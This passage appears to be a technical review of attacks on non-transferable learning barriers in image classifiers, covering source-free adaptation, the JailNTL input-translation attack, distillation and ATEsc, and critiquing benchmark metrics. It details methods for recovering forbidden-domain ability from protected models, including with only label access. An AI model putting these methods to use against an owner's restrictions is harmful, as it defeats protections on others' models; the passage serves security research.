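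The success of PLUE, SHOT and NRC is good evidence that barrier models keep much of the target ability they appear to have lost. An attacker can learn from unlabelled images which pictures belong together, but not which group is called "ship". Even if the images were sorted perfectly into ten groups, naming the groups at random would give an expected accuracy of only 10%. These attacks can get the names only from the attacked model, so it must still connect target images to the right classes to a considerable extent. High accuracy after fine-tuning with labels is weaker evidence of this, because the network can learn the names from the labels.

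### Why one model gives such different results

CUTI-domain's TA after an attack ranged from 9.2% to 63.8%, although all six attacks started from the same weights. Differences in the pseudo-labels probably explain much of this spread. An attack that trains on the model's confident predictions will mostly reinforce the barrier, because a barrier model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers. CoWA followed this pattern and hardly changed any model's accuracy on either domain.

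The design of the barrier also matters. H-NTL and SOPHON train the network towards definite goals on target images, so their raw scores are less likely to grow without limit. SHOT worked best on these two models and had no effect on CUPI-domain, which is consistent with vanishing probabilities hindering the attack. But vanishing probabilities can't be the whole explanation, because SHOT also raised TA to 34.7% for CUTI-domain, whose scores were the most extreme in Hong, Shen and Liu's experiments. SOPHON's model was also easier to adapt because it began with a TA of 24.8%, and its predictions on target images were already varied enough to give every attack some correct pseudo-labels.

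PLUE's success is harder to explain. AdaContrast shares most of its design, yet it reduced models trained with the original NTL method and CUTI-domain to guessing on both domains. The weights alone probably don't explain the difference, since they can't detect errors that all the neighbours share. A few target images with different labels may have been enough for PLUE's contrastive learning to start separating the rest. PLUE may also have had more suitable training settings. The low SA after AdaContrast and DIFO suggests that those runs destroyed the model, as some of the labelled attacks did, and other settings might have given a much higher TA.

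Reporting the highest TA makes sense for an owner who wants to know the worst case, but an attacker without any labels couldn't tell which of the six attacks had worked. A small labelled sample would solve this. With 100 labelled images, the standard error at an accuracy of 60% is about five points, which is small enough to distinguish a successful attack from guessing. Those ten images per class are of little use for training a network from scratch, but they could let an attacker choose PLUE for CUTI-domain and SHOT for SOPHON.

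### The outside model in DIFO

Interpreting DIFO's results requires knowing how well its multimodal model classifies the target images on its own, which Hong and colleagues don't report. Such models can often recognise everyday objects from the class names, without further training. If this one scored well above 42.1%, an attacker would do better to use it directly than to attack H-NTL. The 42.1% would then partly measure how well H-NTL's network can copy another model, rather than how much ability its barrier had hidden. Running DIFO on a network with random weights would help to separate copying from recovered ability.

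The conclusion about H-NTL doesn't depend on DIFO, because SHOT reached 41.9% with no outside model. DIFO failed against the original NTL method and CUTI-domain, which ended at 9.2% even though a second model supplied the training signal. This again points to a problem with the training runs.

### Newer adaptation methods

Research on source-free adaptation has continued since NTLBench. In *Attention Residual Fusion Network with Contrast for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, Shao, Zhang and Wang (2025) add modules that focus on the main object in an image, train the network to match the centre of each image with the whole, and update the class centroids during adaptation. They tested the method on five standard datasets, including Office-Home and VisDA, using ordinary source models initialised with ImageNet weights. *COSMO* (2026) also adapts trained models to unlabelled images.

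Neither method appears to have a published test on a barrier model, and NTLBench seems to be the only study that has tried source-free adaptation on one. The methods' success on ordinary models may not carry over to barrier models. Shao and colleagues rely on earlier findings that target images still cluster in the feature space even when the source model classifies them badly. Barrier training can break up those clusters, especially in methods that act on the features. But their method is meant to reduce negative transfer, where knowledge from the source domain harms performance on the target. A barrier produces negative transfer on purpose, so a method that corrects it could be a stronger attack than the six in NTLBench.

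## Attacks that leave the protected model unchanged

All 15 attacks in NTLBench change the protected model's weights. Keeping the weights private and offering the model only as an online service might stop them, but an attacker who can't retrain the model can change the input images instead, as NTLBench's designers and two other researchers showed in a separate paper. An attacker can also use the protected model to train a new network that doesn't inherit the barrier.

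### Making forbidden images look permitted

JailNTL, an attack by Xiang and colleagues, puts a translator network in front of the model. The translator redraws a target image in the style of the source domain. For example, if a CIFAR-10 model has a barrier against STL-10, the translator makes an STL-10 ship look like a CIFAR-10 ship so the model can classify it correctly.

The attacker needs a few source images, some unlabelled target images and the model's raw output scores. Xiang and colleagues assume that the source images have labels, but none of the attack's losses uses these labels. A permitted user already has source images and access to the service. Xiang and colleagues add that outsiders could get both through a leak or theft.

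The attacker has no matching pairs of STL-10 and CIFAR-10 pictures to learn from. As in a GAN, the translator therefore trains against a discriminator, which tries to tell translated pictures from real source images. This alone wouldn't preserve the content, because a translator could turn every ship into a convincing frog. A reverse translator therefore converts each picture back, and training reduces the difference from the original:

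$$\mathbb{E}_{x_t}\big[\,\|h(g(x_t))-x_t\|_1\,\big]$$

Here $g$ is the translator, $h$ is the reverse translator and $x_t$ is a target image. If $g$ turned a ship into a frog, $h$ would have trouble recovering the same ship. The attack also trains the two translators in the opposite direction, from source to target and back.

Both additions raised TA substantially on a CUTI-domain model with CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target. Translation in one direction gave a TA of only 14.9%. Converting the pictures back raised it to 49.2%, and training in both directions raised it to 64.7%.

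The protected model's outputs also guide the translator. As described earlier, barrier models are unusually confident about target images and assign most of them to one or two classes. JailNTL measures both patterns with entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

For a single prediction, $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$, and low entropy means high confidence. For a batch of images, $p_i is the share of images that the model assigns to class $i$. This entropy is zero if the model puts every image in the same class and 2.30 if it uses ten classes equally often. Training reduces the differences in both entropies between translated target images and real source images. Because the attacker can't compute gradients through a hidden network, Xiang and colleagues estimate them from how the outputs respond to small changes in the input.

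### Comparison with attacks on the weights

Xiang and colleagues tested JailNTL on three pairs of domains with 1% of the source data, which is about 80 images if they used the same 8,000 training images as earlier papers. The table shows SA followed by TA, in per cent. It includes TransNTL, the fine-tuning attack that uses source data, for comparison.

| Source and target | Barrier | No attack | TransNTL, 1% of source data | JailNTL, 1% | JailNTL, 0.5% |
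|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | Original NTL method | 85.6 / 9.8 | 79.8 / 27.2 | 81.2 / 61.4 | 80.1 / 54.6 |
| CIFAR-10, STL-10 | CUTI-domain | 85.8 / 9.0 | 75.7 / 60.3 | 82.5 / 64.7 | 80.9 / 63.0 |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | Original NTL method | 84.5 / 11.0 | 74.8 / 37.7 | 83.7 / 39.8 | 83.0 / 38.8 |
| STL-10, CIFAR-10 | CUTI-domain | 88.3 / 9.9 | 79.4 / 55.9 | 85.6 / 43.5 | 86.4 / 44.9 |
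| VisDA synthetic, VisDA real | Original NTL method | 93.0 / 6.7 | 74.9 / 11.1 | 91.5 / 21.7 | 90.9 / 20.9 |
| VisDA synthetic, VisDA real | CUTI-domain | 94.7 / 10.0 | 86.1 / 33.5 | 93.6 / 25.4 | 93.8 / 20.7 |

The largest gain in TA was 55.7 points, for CUTI-domain with STL-10 as the target. Halving the source data changed the results modestly, and the largest drop was 6.8 points. Two basic fine-tuning attacks with 1% of the data raised TA by at most 3.3 points.

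The gains on VisDA look small. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the larger difference between its domains, but there was also less accuracy to restore. In Hong, Shen and Liu's experiments, a model with no barrier scored 34.0% on VisDA, compared with 62.4% on CIFAR-10 and 68.5% on STL-10. Relative to these scores, JailNTL restored between 55% and 64% of the lost accuracy on VisDA and CIFAR-10, and about 90% on STL-10. Turning CIFAR-10 images into STL-10 images is probably harder because the translator has to add detail that the smaller images lack.

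According to its abstract, JailNTL does much better than existing white-box attacks. JailNTL beat TransNTL by 34.2 points in one case, but TransNTL had the higher TA in two of the six cases, by 12.4 and 8.1 points. TransNTL can also overtake JailNTL when it has more source data. With 10% of the data, it had reached 60.3% on CIFAR-10 against the original NTL method, compared with JailNTL's 39.8%.

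The two attackers also have different data, since TransNTL uses no target images. Source-free adaptation is a closer comparison because it uses unlabelled target images, though it also needs access to the weights. The best such attack in NTLBench reached 52.8% against the original NTL method and 63.8% against CUTI-domain on CIFAR & STL. JailNTL did at least as well on STL-10 without access to the weights, reaching 61.4% and 64.7% respectively, although the experiments differ in other ways.

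An attacker who knows which domain each image came from can avoid JailNTL's losses of SA by sending source images to the model untranslated. Xiang and colleagues translated source images too, because they assumed that the attacker couldn't tell the domains apart. Someone who attacks the weights and knows the domains can likewise keep a copy of the original model for source images.

The attack also worked on three other networks, including ResNet-34. It raised TA by between 39.8 and 58.1 points on STL-10 and by between 5.7 and 14.3 points on VisDA. The 58.1-point gain was against the original NTL method on a wide ResNet, and is larger than the gain reported in the abstract.

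Adding JailNTL's translated pictures to TransNTL's fine-tuning data helped less than one might expect. Against the original NTL method with STL-10 as the target, it raised TransNTL's TA from 27.2% to 30.5%, about half of what JailNTL achieved alone.

Unlike source-free adaptation, JailNTL gives little evidence that a barrier model still recognises target images, because the model only has to classify images that look like source images, which its owner wants it to do. This also makes the attack hard to block, since a model that rejected good translations would probably reject some permitted images too.

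### Hidden scores and limited queries

An owner could return only the predicted label, or limit how many images each user can submit. Xiang and colleagues did not test JailNTL against either restriction, but in a similar experiment they trained the translator without any of the protected model's outputs. The attacker then needs no scores and makes only one query for each image, as an ordinary customer would.

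With CIFAR-10 as the source, the unguided version reached a TA of 59.6% against the original NTL method and 64.0% against CUTI-domain, at most 1.8 points below the full attack. With STL-10 as the source, it reached 32.3% and 37.2%, compared with 39.8% and 43.5% for the full attack. Hiding the scores would therefore weaken the attack somewhat but leave TA at least three times chance. Limiting queries would have a similar effect, because only the guided version has to query the model throughout training.

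If the service returns labels, the attacker can still measure how evenly the model's predictions are spread over the classes. Guidance from class balance alone raised TA by 2.2 and 4.1 points with STL-10 as the source, but made no difference with CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues used batches of five images, which are too small to measure the balance of ten classes well. The balance loss also assumes that the attacker's images are spread evenly over the classes.

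Xiang and colleagues argue from these results that the attack still performs well when it can see only labels. As further evidence, they report that performance on VisDA stayed stable as they lowered the weight of the confidence loss, which needs the scores, to zero while keeping the class-balance loss.

Xiang and colleagues attacked only the original NTL method and CUTI-domain, so the results don't show whether H-NTL, SOPHON or CUPI-domain would resist the attack better. R-CUTI, the defence against TransNTL, might make JailNTL easier because it trains the model to treat slightly altered source images like the originals, and the model may treat imperfect translations the same way.

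### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing network, the teacher. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper models. It does not change the teacher's weights, and the student starts without a barrier to transfer.

Hong, Chen and colleagues ran ordinary distillation as a reference for their main experiments. Their teacher, a ResNet-34 with CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target, had an SA of 90.8% and a TA of 10.4%. They trained a smaller ResNet-18 to match its outputs on source images alone. This student had an SA of 80.4% and a TA of 58.1%, so nearly all of the barrier had gone. When they trained the student on images from both domains, it learned the barrier too, and its TA was 10.5%.

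The teacher classifies source images correctly, so its outputs on them contain little trace of the barrier. A student trained on those outputs starts without the barrier and, like any classifier, learns features that partly carry over to the target domain. Ordinary fine-tuning of the teacher on the same images does little to change the barrier already in its weights.

Distillation is more useful to an attacker with many unlabelled source images, because the teacher can label them. An attacker with plenty of labelled source images could train a classifier without the teacher. Distillation also needs only the teacher's outputs, so an attacker could do it through a service, although each output would be less informative if the service hid the scores. NTLBench doesn't include this attack, even though it is among the simplest.

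### Distillation without real data

Data-free distillation is for people who have the teacher but none of the images it learned from. A generator turns random noise $n$ into synthetic images, and training alternates between the generator $G$ and the student $S$:

$$\max_G\;\min_S\;\mathbb{E}_{n}\big[D_{KL}\big(S(G(n)),\,f(G(n))\big)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the teacher. The generator learns to make images on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ, and the student then learns to match the teacher's outputs on them. Many methods also match the mean and variance of the synthetic images' features to those stored in the teacher's batch normalisation layers from its training data, which helps the images resemble that data.

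With a barrier teacher, both parts of the process drift towards the target domain. The teacher trained on batches that were half source and half target images, so its stored statistics describe a mixture of the two. The search for disagreement drifts because, once the student can classify source-like ships, the largest disagreements occur on target-like ships, which the teacher might classify as frogs. The generator then makes more of those images, and the student learns to classify them as frogs too. These wrong labels also conflict with what the student is learning about the source task.

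This can prevent the student from learning even the permitted task. Hong, Chen and colleagues tested three existing methods, DFQ, CMI and NAYER. With a VGG-13 teacher whose SA on CIFAR-10 was 92.7%, the students reached 42.7%, 9.9% and 10.6% respectively. Hong, Chen and colleagues point out that an owner could therefore use NTL as a defence against copying.

A toy experiment by Hong, Chen and colleagues suggests that the defence against copying depends on how the barrier works. The task was to sort points in a plane into three classes, and the teachers had no batch normalisation. When the teacher was trained with the full NTL loss, its student could end up doing no better than guessing. When they removed either the feature term or the output term from that loss, the student scored over 99% on the source domain. The result also varied with the starting positions of the synthetic points, so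 it is only weak evidence that the combination of terms prevents copying.

### Sorting the synthetic images

Hong, Chen and colleagues propose ATEsc, a method that tries to identify the misleading images and stop the student from learning the teacher's answers to them. It relies on adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an image that an attacker computes to change the model's answer.

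A barrier teacher separates source images into many classes, so most of them lie close to a class boundary and a tiny change can alter their label. The teacher puts target images into one distant cluster with a single label, so the same change usually doesn't alter theirs. ATEsc therefore perturbs every synthetic image and treats it as source-like if the teacher's label changes and target-like if it doesn't.

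The student then trains on

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{fragile}}\big[D_{KL}(S(x),f(x))\big]-\min\Big\{1,\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\text{robust}}\big[D_{KL}(S(x),f(x))\big]\Big\}$$

The first term trains the student to match the teacher's outputs on fragile, source-like images. The second, the forgetting term, trains it to give different outputs from the teacher on robust, target-like images. The table shows the students' SA and TA with CIFAR-10 as the source and STL-10 as the target. The VGG-13 teacher had an SA of 92.7 and a TA of 10.6, and the ResNet-34 teacher had 90.8 and 10.4.

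| Teacher and student | Method | Without ATEsc | Fragile images only | Full ATEsc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, VGG-11 | DFQ | 42.7 / 10.4 | 63.0 / 10.4 | 62.3 / 31.5 |
| VGG-13, VGG-11 | CMI | 9.9 / 11.2 | 53.6 / 38.3 | 58.6 / 32.5 |
| VGG-13, VGG-11 | NAYER | 10.6 / 10.4 | 62.7 / 23.7 | 69.7 / 42.3 |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | DFQ | 52.5 / 11.8 | 68.0 / 22.5 | 66.2 / 51.6 |
| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | CMI | 37.7 / 11.0 | 49.8 / 33.9 | 44.7 / 32.9 |
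| ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | NAYER | 48.7 / 10.4 | 64.4 / 40.2 | 52.7 / 39.2 |

Sorting the images raised SA in every row, by 12.1 to 52.1 points. The forgetting term had mixed effects. Hong, Chen and colleagues also tested it with house numbers from SVHN as the source and MNIST-M digits as the target, making twelve comparisons in all. Adding the term raised TA in eight and lowered SA in eight.

The students were still much worse than their teachers on CIFAR-10, where the best was 23 points lower. On SVHN, the best student reached 91.7%, compared with 94.4% for its teacher. The synthetic images are probably a better substitute for digits than for photographs.

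An owner who knew about ATEsc could try to remove the difference it relies on, for example by keeping target images close to the boundaries between classes. Hong, Chen and colleagues call for defences against their method but do not test any.

### Whether the student has broken the barrier

Hong, Chen and colleagues want the student to learn only the permitted task. They are mainly concerned with an untrusted teacher whose barrier hides a backdoor, which causes a wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern. Without ATEsc, students often inherited the backdoor almost completely. They see ATEsc as a way to recover the permitted ability without the harmful behaviour.

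The result is worse for an owner who wants to keep the model from working on STL-10. The best student on that target had a TA of 51.6%, about five times its teacher's. This accuracy probably comes from ordinary transfer rather than hidden ability in the teacher, because the student's TA was 78% of its SA, close to the 74% for the supervised reference model in NTLBench. ATEsc therefore recovers permitted ability directly, and some forbidden ability follows because the student has no barrier. The teacher's barrier remains intact but doesn't protect the owner from someone who uses the student instead.

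ATEsc is a realistic threat only in some situations. It needs no real images, but it needs the teacher's weights, since Hong, Chen and colleagues treated every teacher as white-box. An attacker with the weights and some unlabelled STL-10 images could probably do better with source-free adaptation.

### Attackers missing from NTLBench

None of NTLBench's attacks combines source and target images, although a permitted user who wants to misuse a model may well have both. JailNTL shows that an attacker with both can succeed even without access to the weights. ATEsc falls outside the benchmark's three groups of attackers because it uses no real data.

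The benchmark measures accuracy only after an attack has modified the protected network. To cover attacks that leave the network unchanged, it would have to test a translator together with the protected model, and a distilled student by itself. Resistance to fine-tuning may not help against either kind of attack. SOPHON, for example, trains weights from which fine-tuning makes little progress, but JailNTL doesn't fine-tune the model, and distillation trains different weights.

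Neither attack covers a case that Hong and colleagues raise, in which the attacker has a large collection of images from outside both domains. Earlier research has used such images instead of synthetic ones to distill ordinary teachers. With a barrier teacher, the outcome would probably depend on how many of the images trigger the barrier, and ATEsc's sorting step might remove some of those.

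## Metrics for judging whether a barrier holds

NTLBench scores a barrier by overall performance (OA), which combines source accuracy (SA) and target accuracy (TA) in one number. Hong and colleagues apply the same formula before and after an attack. But permitted users depend on the SA of the model they receive, while an attacker cares about the TA of the model the attack produces.

### What OA rewards

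The formula can be rearranged:

$$\mathrm{OA}=\frac{\mathrm{SA}+(100-\mathrm{TA})}{2}=50+\frac{\mathrm{SA}-\mathrm{TA}}{2}$$

OA therefore depends only on the gap between SA and TA. A model with an SA of 90% and a TA of 40% scores 75, and so does a model with an SA of 60% and a TA of 10%. Most owners would prefer one to the other, because the first retains too much accuracy on the target domain and the second performs poorly on the source domain.

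Some gap exists even without a barrier, because ordinarily trained models often transfer badly. On DomainNet, this gap is large enough that the unprotected model ranks first.

| Model on DomainNet | SA | TA | Calculation | OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised reference, no barrier | 45.6 | 9.9 | (45.6 + 90.1) / 2 | 67.9 |
| H-NTL | 33.3 | 2.1 | (33.3 + 97.9) / 2 | 65.6 |
| SOPHON | 30.1 | 2.5 | (30.1 + 97.5) / 2 | 63.8 |
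| CUTI-domain | 14.0 | 2.0 | (14.0 + 98.0) / 2 | 56.0 |
| Original NTL method | 7.6 | 1.4 | (7.6 + 98.6) / 2 | 53.1 |
| CUPI-domain | 0.8 | 0.3 | (0.8 + 99.7) / 2 | 50.3 |

An OA means little without the reference model's OA on the same data. H-NTL lowered TA by 7.8 points and SA by 12.3, so its OA of 65.6 was below the reference model's. On its own, 65.6 might look like a moderate success, since an unprotected model scores 61.3 on a different dataset pair, CIFAR & STL.

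OA also rises when TA falls below the accuracy of random guessing, although this makes the model no safer for the owner. In a ten-class task, lowering TA from 10% to 1% adds 4.5 points to OA.

An owner could instead limit how far SA may drop and compare TA only among the methods that stay within the limit. Deng and colleagues first state SOPHON's training problem in this form, with a tolerance $\lambda$ for how much the source loss may rise. With a limit of five points of SA, all five methods in NTLBench qualify on digits, and all except SOPHON qualify on CIFAR & STL. On Office-Home only the original NTL method qualifies, and it lowers TA from the reference model's 36.9% to 32.4%. No method qualifies on DomainNet. This comparison is more useful than a ranking by OA for someone deciding whether to use a barrier at all.

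The choice of score also affected the models that NTLBench tested, because Hong and colleagues chose settings by the OA measured before any attack. SOPHON was designed to resist fine-tuning, which this score does not measure, so the search could have favoured settings that give little resistance.

### OA after an attack

OA becomes more misleading once an attack has changed the model, because TA is low both when the barrier works and when the attack has badly damaged the model. The table shows four results from fine-tuning all the weights on labelled target data. The attacker kept the final layer in direct-all and reset it in initFC-all.

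| Model and attack | SA | TA | Calculation | OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTI-domain, direct-all | 10.1 | 8.8 | (10.1 + 91.2) / 2 | 50.7 |
| SOPHON, direct-all | 68.0 | 72.9 | (68.0 + 27.1) / 2 | 47.6 |
| H-NTL, direct-all | 84.7 | 53.3 | (84.7 + 46.7) / 2 | 65.7 |
| H-NTL, initFC-all | 19.0 | 10.4 | (19.0 + 89.6) / 2 | 54.3 |

CUTI-domain and SOPHON differ by only about three points of OA, but the attack gave the SOPHON attacker a good STL-10 classifier and the CUTI-domain attacker nothing useful. For H-NTL, OA ranks the attacks in the wrong order. A lower score should indicate a more serious attack, but the run that destroyed the model scored 11 points lower than the run that broke the barrier.

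OA can even rise while a barrier weakens. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned all of SOPHON's weights on source data, TA rose from 24.8% to 32.2%. SA rose by more, so OA rose from 72.4 to 75.6.

Hong and colleagues seem to have noticed part of the problem. They identify the most serious source-data attack on each method by the lowest OA, but use the highest TA for attacks that use target data. If they had used the lowest OA for attacks with unlabelled target data, the most serious one on the original NTL method would have been AdaContrast, which reduced the model to chance-level accuracy on both domains, instead of PLUE, which raised TA to 52.8%.

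SA after an attack is mainly useful as a diagnostic, since a collapse of both accuracies suggests that the attack needs better settings.

### The highest target accuracy over all attacks

An attacker needs only one attack to work. For a set of attacks $A$, the relevant figure is therefore

$$\mathrm{TA}^{*}=\max_{a\in A}\;\mathrm{TA}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{TA}(a)$ is the target accuracy after attack $a$. An average would let a barrier make up for one complete failure with several attacks that were never likely to succeed.

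The attacks used to test a barrier should include everything a given attacker could do, even attacks that use only part of the attacker's data. Under labelled fine-tuning, CUTI-domain's highest target-domain accuracy (TA) was 15.9%, the lowest maximum of the five methods. But an attacker with labels can also ignore them and run PLUE, which reached a TA of 63.8% against CUTI-domain.

The next table applies this rule to the CIFAR & STL results. The column for labelled target data shows the highest TA among the labelled and unlabelled attacks. The last column shows the share of the accuracy lost to the barrier that the best attack restored. Full recovery means reaching the reference model's TA of 65.7%.

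| Method | TA before attack | Source data | Unlabelled target data | Labelled target data | All 15 attacks | Best attack | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original NTL method | 9.9 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 52.8 | PLUE | 77% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 63.8 | PLUE | 97% |
| H-NTL | 9.9 | 63.7 | 42.1 | 53.3 | 63.7 | TransNTL | 96% |
| SOPHON | 24.8 | 60.1 | 56.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | direct-all | 118% |
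| CUPI-domain | 11.3 | 60.6 | 43.6 | 58.4 | 60.6 | TransNTL | 91% |

Before any attack, four of the five methods were within 1.4 points of each other. After the attacks, every method had a TA above 50%, and the order had changed. CUTI-domain ranked first under labelled fine-tuning but fourth over all 15 attacks. The original NTL method performed best.

That ranking could change with further testing, because the highest TA is only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve, and adding attacks can never reduce it. JailNTL, the attack by Xiang and colleagues that redraws the input images, is not among the benchmark's 15 attacks, and it raised the original NTL method's TA to 61.4% on STL-10. That was a separately trained model, but a similar result on the NTLBench model would erase the method's lead over CUPI-domain.

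Failed training runs may also make the original NTL method look better than it is. Four of the ten attacks that used target data left it with an SA below 25%, and its 52.8% depends on PLUE alone.

Small differences in the table are not meaningful. If one tenth of STL-10's 13,000 labelled images formed the test set, the standard error at 60% accuracy would be about 1.4 points, so CUTI-domain's 63.8% and H-NTL's 63.7% are effectively equal. Taking the maximum of 15 noisy results also inflates the figure slightly, unless the tester chooses the best attack on one set of images and measures it on another. All the results come from one dataset pair and one network.

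The "all 15 attacks" column also combines attacks that require different data. For example, a permitted user with only source images can run TransNTL but not PLUE. An owner who knows what data an attacker is likely to have should use the column for that attacker.

### What the attacker could have done without the barrier, or without the model

The share restored for SOPHON can exceed 100% because the attacker trained on labelled STL-10 images and the reference model did not. The share therefore reflects both the removal of the barrier and ordinary learning from new data.

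Separating them takes two more experiments with the same data. One fine-tunes the supervised reference model, which shows what the attacker would have gained from the network if it had no barrier. The other trains a network from scratch, which shows what the attacker could have achieved without anyone else's model. With $P$ for the accuracy of the protected model after fine-tuning, $R$ for the fine-tuned reference model and $S$ for training from scratch, the share of the model's value that remains available to the attacker is

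$$\rho=\frac{P-S}{R-S}$$

The attacker's remaining share of the benefit is $(P - S)/(R - S)$. A value of zero or below means the protected model doesn't help the attacker, and a value of one means the barrier has achieved nothing against this attack. For example, if $P$ is 60%, $R$ is 80% and $S$ is 50%, the attacker still gets a third of the benefit.

NTLBench doesn't run its 15 attacks on the reference model or train a network from scratch for comparison. Doing both would add 16 results to the existing 75. The attacks on the reference model should include those that don't use target labels, because source-free adaptation was designed to raise the TA of ordinary models, and the noisy images in TransNTL may do the same. For example, if the reference model reached 75% under PLUE, CUTI-domain's 63.8% would no longer look like a nearly complete recovery.

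Deng and colleagues ran both comparisons for SOPHON. The table shows accuracy on the target after 20 epochs for models first trained on ImageNette. CINIC-10 extends CIFAR-10 with downsized ImageNet images.

| Network and target | From scratch | Unprotected model, fine-tuned | SOPHON model, fine-tuned | Benefit of the unprotected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAFormer, CIFAR-10 | 62.7 | 84.9 | 14.3 | 22.2 |
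| CAFormer, CINIC-10 | 51.3 | 74.4 | 8.8 | 23.1 |
| CAFormer, STL-10 | 46.3 | 71.7 | 11.0 | 25.4 |
| CAFormer, MNIST | 98.4 | 99.0 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| CAFormer, SVHN | 84.8 | 93.2 | 19.6 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 61.5 | 70.9 | 16.7 | 9.4 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 70.0 | 73.4 | 11.9 | 3.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 12.0 | −0.6 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 18.0 | 5.8 |

The last column shows that the unprotected model sometimes gave an attacker little or no advantage, even though the SOPHON column looks equally impressive in every row. An attacker can reach 98.4% on MNIST without the model, so the barrier takes away only 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected ResNet-18 did no better than a network with random starting weights. In such cases $\rho$ is useless because it divides by a number close to zero, and a tester should report the three accuracies instead.

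Training from scratch and fine-tuning the unprotected model each need their own training settings. In Deng and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training from scratch worked best with a learning rate of 0.01, reaching 62.8% accuracy, while fine-tuning the unprotected model worked best with 0.001, reaching 87.2%. At 0.01, the fine-tuned model averaged 41.9%, so using that rate for both would have made fine-tuning look worse than training from scratch.

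An attacker can also usually start from another pretrained model instead of training from scratch. Deng and colleagues call training from scratch the attacker's worst case, which is right if the protected model is the only one available. If a free ImageNet model can reach 80% with the same images, the attacker has no use for a protected model that reaches 75%, even if training from scratch reaches only 50%. A useful test would compare the protected model with the best free model as well as with training from scratch.

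### Accuracy against the number of examples

How much an attacker gains from someone else's model depends heavily on how much data the attacker has. With ten images per class, the model may make the difference between a working classifier and a useless one, but with thousands it may not help at all. A test at a single amount of data, such as NTLBench's 10% of the training set, can't show this.

The metric that Ding and colleagues introduced with their pruning method, NTP, covers a range of amounts. They fine-tune the protected model on target sets of different sizes and plot its accuracy against the number of images $n$, on a logarithmic scale. They plot a second curve for training from scratch. The area under the sample-wise learning curve, or SLC-AUC, is the area between the two:

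$$\text{SLC-AUC}=\int\big[P(n)-S(n)\big]\;d(\log n)$$

The value is positive if the model helps the attacker overall and negative if it hurts the attacker. On the logarithmic scale, going from 100 images to 1,000 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. This keeps large datasets, where the model matters least, from dominating the score.

For example, suppose training from scratch reaches 30%, 50% and 80% with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, and fine-tuning reaches 60%, 70% and 80%. Fine-tuning's advantage, as a fraction, is 0.30, 0.20 and 0. With base-10 logarithms and straight lines between the points, the area is 0.25 for the first tenfold step and 0.10 for the second, or 0.35 in total. Dividing by the two steps gives 0.175, an average advantage of 17.5 percentage points. This average is easier to interpret than the raw area, which changes with the base of the logarithm and the range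 of sizes.

Ding and colleagues calculated the score for 20 pairs of digit datasets with a VGG-11 network. It was positive for all 20 pairs with both the original NTL method (average 1.04) and CUTI-domain (average 1.27). With NTP it was negative for 16 pairs and averaged −0.40, although the paper's abstract gives −0.54. So both older methods left models worth stealing, even though they reduce TA to about 10% on digits before any attack, whereas on this evidence NTP mostly did not.

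The main table lacks one of the two comparisons, an unprotected VGG-11, so readers can't tell from it whether the older methods reduced the attacker's advantage a little or not at all.

The area can also hide the case that matters most to an owner, where an attacker gains from taking the model. Suppose that with 100 images, fine-tuning is 20 points better than training from scratch, with 1,000 it is equal, and with 10,000 it is 20 points worse. The differences cancel and the score is zero, yet an attacker with 100 images still has a good reason to take the model. An attacker with 10,000 would train from scratch instead, so counting only the positive differences would better reflect the attacker's choice.

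One of Ding and colleagues' results shows why testers should publish the curves along with the area. With MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, the score is 0.23 for the original NTL method and 2.03 for CUTI-domain, so CUTI-domain looks much easier to repurpose. But in a separate test on the same pair, with 10% of the data and the default learning rate, NTL reached 79% accuracy and CUTI-domain only 56%. The curves may cross, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way. Lower learning rates raised CUTI-domain's accuracy to 96%, so a score computed at one rate can greatly understate what an attacker could achieve.

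The length of training also complicates the results. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned for 30 epochs at every sample size, in batches of 256, which gives 30 steps with 256 images and 3,000 steps with 25,600. The left end of the curve therefore reflects short training as well as scarce data, and an attacker with few images could easily train for longer.

Ding and colleagues also use two scores that take less computation, LogME and self-challenging Fisher discriminant analysis. These use only a model's features to estimate how well it will transfer, without fine-tuning. Both fell on the target domain after NTP. But NTP trains the network to reduce a Fisher term on target features, so a low Fisher score partly just confirms that the training worked. Both scores also describe the weights as released, while whether the barrier holds depends on what an attacker can turn those weights into.

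### Steps and computing time

A barrier that an attacker can eventually remove may still be useful if removing it takes a lot of work. The simplest measure of that work is the number of training steps needed to reach a target accuracy, which can depend strongly on the target the tester chooses.

Whether a barrier appears to hold can depend on the accuracy threshold, as Deng and colleagues' results with the Adam optimiser on CIFAR-10 show. The SOPHON model needed about 20 epochs, or 5,000 steps, to reach 50% accuracy, whereas training from scratch passed 50% in the first epoch. By this measure, the protected model is a far worse starting point than no model. But training from scratch levelled off at around 65%, while the SOPHON model reached 75.6% within 50 epochs, so an attacker who needs 70% could get there with the protected model but not by training from scratch. The unprotected model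 passed both 50% and 70% in one epoch.

Deng and colleagues' comparison of 40 to 50 epochs with three or four has the same problem. The longer training produces a better model, so the two epoch counts don't measure the training needed to reach the same result. Plotting accuracy against training steps for all three models would avoid this.

The result for the diffusion model is clearer. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, its error was 0.705, still worse than the 0.614 that training from scratch reached after one epoch. Within the 20 epochs tested, fine-tuning the protected model therefore reached no error threshold sooner than training from scratch did.

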